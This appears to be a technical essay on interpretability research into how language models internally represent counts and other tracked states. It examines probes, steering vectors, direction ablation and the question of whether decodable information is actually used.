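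Training can also create hidden steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that works through six internal steps instead of writing words, and found that a probe could read an intermediate result throughout those steps. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compared ordinary training with and without written steps. In the model trained without them, the answer became readable gradually and most clearly near the output layer, while in the model trained with them, it was readable at every depth once the steps were in the text.

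Some answers can be predicted from a model's internal state before it starts to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for yes-or-no answers at the last token before the reasoning begins. Kudo and colleagues note that in an earlier post with the same title, Cox could predict answers to sports questions at that point but had trouble with logical deduction. On MMLU questions, Han and colleagues used a probe to predict Qwen3-8B's final choice before the model had mentioned any option. The probe's accuracy was 40 points higher than always guessing the most common letter, and when the model was going to be wrong, the probe usually predicted its wrong answer. Recalling a fact may need only one pass through the model, so "not yet computed" describes only some kinds of reasoning question.

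### Following a state that depends on a count

Counting identical items means updating a total that appears nowhere in the text. Tracking an object as it moves is similar, since each move changes the current state. Dai and Fan found that in both tasks, replacing the activations of the last few items with those from another sequence carries over that sequence's count or object state. But written reasoning let models follow several times as many moves, while it barely changes how far they can count identical items.

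A 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B combined both demands in a simulated login system. Three failed attempts lock the account, and logging out resets the failure count to zero. The third failure produces the same error message as the first two, so the model can detect the lock only by counting failures. The test used about 4,000 sessions and a linear probe for six states, including "two failures" and "locked".

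The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a guess based only on the words of the session. When the outcome depended on the order of events, the probe was right 80.8% of the time, while no method that ignored the order could exceed 60.4%. The activations therefore reflect the order of events. But among those order-dependent cases, the probe distinguished "two failures" from "locked" only 50.8% of the time, and stating the rules at the start raised this only to 56%.

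The probe's accuracy changed with the time since the last failed attempt. Straight after a failure, it correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time, but this fell to 10% after five to eight uneventful turns. For "locked", accuracy rose from 59% to as much as 96%. A probe that relied on the time since the last failure would produce both trends without using a count. Two further probes, trained on separate halves of the data, agreed on only 34% of the cases that the first probe got wrong. They should have agreed more often if the model had represented a definite but wrong number.

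This makes a clear count of failures unlikely in this small model, but linear probes alone can't rule one out, especially in sessions with varied text. Also, no one asked the model how many failures there had been. In Hasani and colleagues' experiments, counts carried over between lists much better when the question came first, so asking for the number of failures at the start of the session might produce a readable count.

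## What a decodable count does and does not explain

A probe can decode the correct count, 11, from a model's activations even when the model answers 12. The conclusion that the model represents the correct count internally but fails to output it depends on four claims, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the count | Test a probe on new prompts whose length and other features don't reveal the count |
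| Later layers could use it in this form | Copy the activations into another prompt and check whether the model turns them into the right number |
| Later layers do use it | Change only the count in the activations and check whether the answer changes to match |
| A fault in this use causes the wrong answer | Repair the suspected fault and check that wrong answers become right and right ones stay right |

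Any of these claims can be true while the next one is false.

### What a probe can establish

If a probe finds the right number in the activations at the answer position, the model has not lost count by that point, and researchers can focus their search for the fault on the steps that follow. A readable count also suggests repairs, such as Garcia's retraining of the digit rows.

Probes can help detect wrong answers even if the model doesn't use the count they read. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trained two probes for each of four vision-language models, one to predict the true number of objects and the other to predict the model's answer. When the two probes disagree, the model's answer is probably wrong.

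Probe results can also suggest that an exact count is missing. Dai and Fan fitted ridge probes at several depths in six models that were counting identical symbols. For lists below each model's counting capacity, the best probe's rounded predictions were about as accurate as the model's answers in three models, and 19 to 38 percentage points more accurate in the other three. Just beyond that capacity, no probe was right more than 11% of the time, and the models' own answers were right more often than the probes. The first claim therefore lacks support for these longer lists. The model may encode only an approximate length, with no exact count to misreport.

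Even below capacity, a count that is readable early may be lost later. In all six models, probe accuracy was highest at the earliest points measured and had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points at the last.

### From readable to usable

*RepProbe* offers a simple argument for the second claim. The output layer and the probe are both linear maps, so if they receive the same final vector, any count the probe recovers is in a form the output layer could use.

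The argument shows that some set of output rows would give the right answer, but not that the model has those rows. We can also conclude little from it about probes in earlier layers, because later layers may transform or not use the information those probes read.

Probes can read information even from an untrained network, which has not learned to use it. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) trained probes to predict the day of the year from a model's activations, representing each day by the sine and cosine of its angle on a 365-day circle. In Pythia-1.4B, the probes reached an R² of 0.956 when the model's weights were still random and 0.998 at the end of its training.

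The name of the month is enough to explain the first figure. Suppose each month covers 30° of the circle and a probe always predicts the average position of the days in that month. Its R² is then

(sin 15° / (π/12))² ≈ 0.977

Layers with random weights still pass on some information about which tokens they received, so a probe can detect "March" in a network that has learned nothing about calendars.

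The same could happen with counts. In an untrained transformer, attention is nearly uniform. If a prompt has n apples and m other tokens, the apples make up about n/(n + m) of the average that reaches the last position. With 3 to 15 apples and 20 other tokens, a straight line fitted to this fraction predicts n with an R² of about 0.99. So a high probe score on repeated words doesn't require a learned counting mechanism. Running the probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score comes from the architecture alone.

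The CountScope experiments by Hasani and colleagues test the second claim better, because the model itself decodes the count. The counts passed this test, at least in short lists of identical items.

### Why some steering works

To show that the model does use a count, researchers have to change it and watch the answer. If they add a small vector αv to the activations, an answer's score changes by approximately

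α · (g · v)

where g is the gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest. Steering along v can work only if v has a large enough component along g. But fitting a probe doesn't involve g. The probe's weights avoid directions with a lot of unrelated variation, so they may contain little of the movement that later layers respond to.

This may be one reason Shan and colleagues could not steer the count with a ridge direction. They fitted the direction on passages with ten records but tested it on passages with three. At each layer, they pushed every token of the last record one standard deviation along the direction. The running index in ten-record passages has a standard deviation of 2.9, so this should have raised the probe's reading by up to about three records. Instead, most of the answers that changed became lower. Pushing along random directions also made the answers too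 low, so those changes may have been unrelated to the count.

The ridge direction may also have been poorly suited to the test passages. Neither model correctly counted any of the ten held-out passages with ten records, so the direction came from a setting where direct counting fails.

Hasani and colleagues instead steered the model with differences between average activations. Their score averages the rise in the intended number's probability and the fall in the original answer's. It was 0.69, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.60 for shifts of one, two, three and four items. Steering that only lowers the original answer's probability can score up to 0.5, because a probability can fall by at most 1. The intended number's probability must therefore have risen by at least 0.38, 0.32, 0.70 and 0.20 on average. This is good evidence that the model uses these differences, although the effect for four items may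 be small.

The type of vector is one likely reason for the different results. When Ait Hou and colleagues tried both types on Qwen 2.5 32B, differences between averages also worked better than probe directions. But they made these changes at the answer position, where the averages for different lengths also differ in the answer the model is about to give, so their vectors may have changed the answer directly rather than the count. Hasani and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the items in the list.

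How each model gathers the total probably matters too. In short lists, the answer tends to follow the largest count at any item, so changing one item can change the total. In the long passages, retrieval heads collect information from all the records, so intervening on one of three records changes only part of what they collect. Hasani and colleagues also changed six layers together, while Shan and colleagues changed one at a time. Testing both kinds of vector on both kinds of text, with the same layers, would show which difference matters most.

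### Removing what a probe reads

The question of whether a model uses what a probe reads is older than the work on counting. Fadnavis and colleagues trace it to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks of 2019. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing, which erases the information a probe can read and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Ravichander and colleagues argued in the same year that high probe accuracy does not show that a property matters for a task. When Gurnee and Tegmark read places and dates from Llama-2 in 2024, they warned that the model might not use what their probes had found.

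Fadnavis and colleagues tested this with questions such as how many days there are between 15 March and 22 June. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answered 42% of them correctly. In its second layer, a probe read the day of the year with an R² of 0.981. The researchers then removed various sets of directions from the activations x in that layer:

x̃ = x − UᵀUx

The rows of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the removed directions. The last column of the table gives the length of the removed part as a share of the length of x.

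| What they removed | Accuracy lost, in points | Share of length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four random directions | 0.04 | 4% |
| Four directions from the probe | 0.6 | 3% |
| 50 date-related features | 11.5 | 58% |
| Four directions from differences between dates' averages | 18.5 | not given |
| Four directions found by a search | 42 | 19% |

Removing the directions the probe read made almost no difference, while removing the four directions the search found left no correct answers. The researchers conclude that the model computes durations in directions the probe doesn't read. The two sets were about 88° apart, but this adds little evidence, because two random sets of k directions in a d-dimensional space are typically about arccos √(k/d) apart, which is also 88° here. A model can also use two perpendicular directions together, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it compared the space left in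 a line with the length of the next word.

The search is the most disputable part of the study. It is a variant of Distributed Alignment Search, which normally looks for directions that can be swapped between two prompts to produce a specific new answer. This version removes the directions instead of swapping them. The paper says the search is trained to minimise the error on the right answer, but the negative loss values and a later description indicate that it maximises that error. Such a search can find directions whose removal harms the model's answers even if the dates aren't stored there.

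Several results suggest that this may have happened. With all four directions removed, the model stopped giving whole numbers. The right answer's negative log-probability rose by about 69, while an even spread of probability over Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give a value of only 12.5, so the model was doing much worse than guessing the date. Removing the directions one at a time raised this value by a total of only 1.16. Features aligned with the directions responded to the word "is", although another analysis found the directions closest to the names of months.

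However, the model's accuracy on simple sums and number sequences did not change, and it fell by 10 points on questions about how many items remain after some are taken away. Removing the 50 features took away much more of the activations but did less harm, so the size of the removal alone doesn't explain the effect. On duration questions worded differently, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%. The four directions probably contribute to answering duration questions, but it is unclear whether they carry the calculation or something else needed for the answer.

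It is also unclear where the researchers removed the directions. One description places the removal at the token just before the answer, but the pseudocode doesn't specify a position. If they changed only that token, later layers could still get both dates from the tokens that mention them. Removing the probe's directions would then have little effect, even if the model normally used that kind of date information.

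In another test, on single-digit addition, removing the probe's directions again did not reduce performance, while removing the directions found by the search reduced it by 68 points. This test had only 25 prompts, so a probe with 2,304 weights could fit them perfectly.

The study is therefore good evidence that a model may not need the directions a probe reads, but it does not show that readable information is usually unused. Its table suggests otherwise, because removing the differences between the dates' average activations lowered performance by 18.5 points. Shan and colleagues found a similar effect in counting when they removed three directions based on the average activations for each total. In both studies, the model depended on directions in which the average activations differed.

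### Four faults that look the same to a probe

A model can give a wrong answer even when researchers have confirmed that the right count is present. The output layer may give the count too little weight, or a late block may raise the score of another number. The representations of neighbouring counts may be too close together for the model to distinguish reliably, although a probe can. Or the model may base its answer on something other than the count. The next table shows the results to expect from each fault acting alone.

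| Fault | Patching | Ablation | Change of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned output | Swapping only the count in the final vector changes the probe's reading but hardly affects the digit | Removing a late block doesn't bring back the right digit | Questions about the count that don't need a digit can still succeed |
| Late overwriting | Using the block's output from a same-count prompt that the model gets right corrects the answer | Removing the block corrects the answer and spoils few others | Wording or separators that don't trigger the block lead to the right answer |
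| Crowded counts | Swaps between distant counts work better than swaps between neighbours | Removing one late block doesn't help, and removing retrieval heads adds errors | Rough comparisons succeed where exact totals fail |
| Unused count | Swapping only the count has no effect at any layer | Removing the count changes neither right nor wrong answers | Other questions about the same count also fail unless another cue helps |

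Garcia proposes a test of the misaligned-output account. If the account is correct, retraining the digit rows should work when the model chooses only among digits but fail when it writes freely, and retraining earlier layers should work in both cases. The results mostly match these predictions, but they would also fit other faults. Retrained digit rows can decode a count that a late block has overridden or that the model never used, and their failure in free writing does not show how the model represents the count.

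The same problem affects Garcia's test in instruct mode, where the first-token digit was right only 22% of the time, although a probe's R² was at least 0.9996. Retraining the nine rows raised accuracy to 99.9%. The gap is therefore not limited to raw text prompts, but this result doesn't identify its cause.

A comparison task is more informative. If only the digit rows were at fault, Qwen3-8B should be able to identify which of two animals a passage mentions more often. It performed at chance in Garcia's small test of this, which fits an unused count better than a fault confined to the digit rows. But the model could also have trouble comparing the counts. Since it answers most natural-language counting questions correctly, any failure to use the count must depend on the prompt.

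The order in which information becomes readable is weaker evidence. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, probes for the true count stopped improving in earlier layers, while probes for the model's answer performed best near the end. Any of the four faults could produce this pattern, because the final vector must contain the answer whatever caused the error. The pattern is therefore consistent with a late block replacing the count, but it doesn't show that this happens.

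Ablation results can also be ambiguous. If removing a late block corrects an answer, the block may have overwritten a clear count, or it may have changed the choice between two numbers that the model scored almost equally. Checking how many correct answers the same removal spoils helps to distinguish these cases. This ambiguity is one reason why repairs that do not transfer between models are weak evidence for a common fault.

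The faults can also occur together. In Shan and colleagues' Qwen results, the average activations for totals of 8 to 10 were only 6% as far apart as those for totals of 1 to 3. If the gaps between digit scores shrink in the same proportion, a push only 6% as strong is enough to change the answer. A late block could then turn a 9 into a 10 without changing a 2. Either removing the block or separating the large counts more clearly would correct the error, so neither repair alone would show which fault caused it.

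### What it means for a model to know a count

In the weakest sense, a model represents a count if someone can work out the count from its activations. By that standard, even an untrained network can represent which day of the year a prompt mentions. The standard is too weak to explain why a trained model gives a wrong answer, because the model may not use the information.

A more useful definition requires the count to guide the model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku meets this requirement when it uses its character count to break lines, whether or not it could output the number for a user. Qwen3-8B doesn't meet it on Garcia's synthetic passages, where neither the digits it outputs nor its comparisons reflect the decodable count.

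Classifiers can also test whether a model represents a number similarly across different items and tasks. When the models answered directly, Shan and colleagues' classifiers for the total were much less accurate on flower passages than on the city passages they were trained on. When the models reasoned in writing first, accuracy was only 2 percentage points lower on flower passages in Qwen and no lower in Gemma. The representation of the total at the answer position evidently depends less on the items once the model has written them out.

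Reasoning may do more than let a model say what it already knows. A model that can enumerate a list correctly knows how to count it in a practical sense, but it may not have a usable total before it starts writing. Writing out the steps can create that total or make an existing one easier to use. To distinguish these cases, researchers could change the internal count that a probe can read before the model begins to enumerate. If the final answer still matches the written list, the model has counted again instead of reporting the earlier count.
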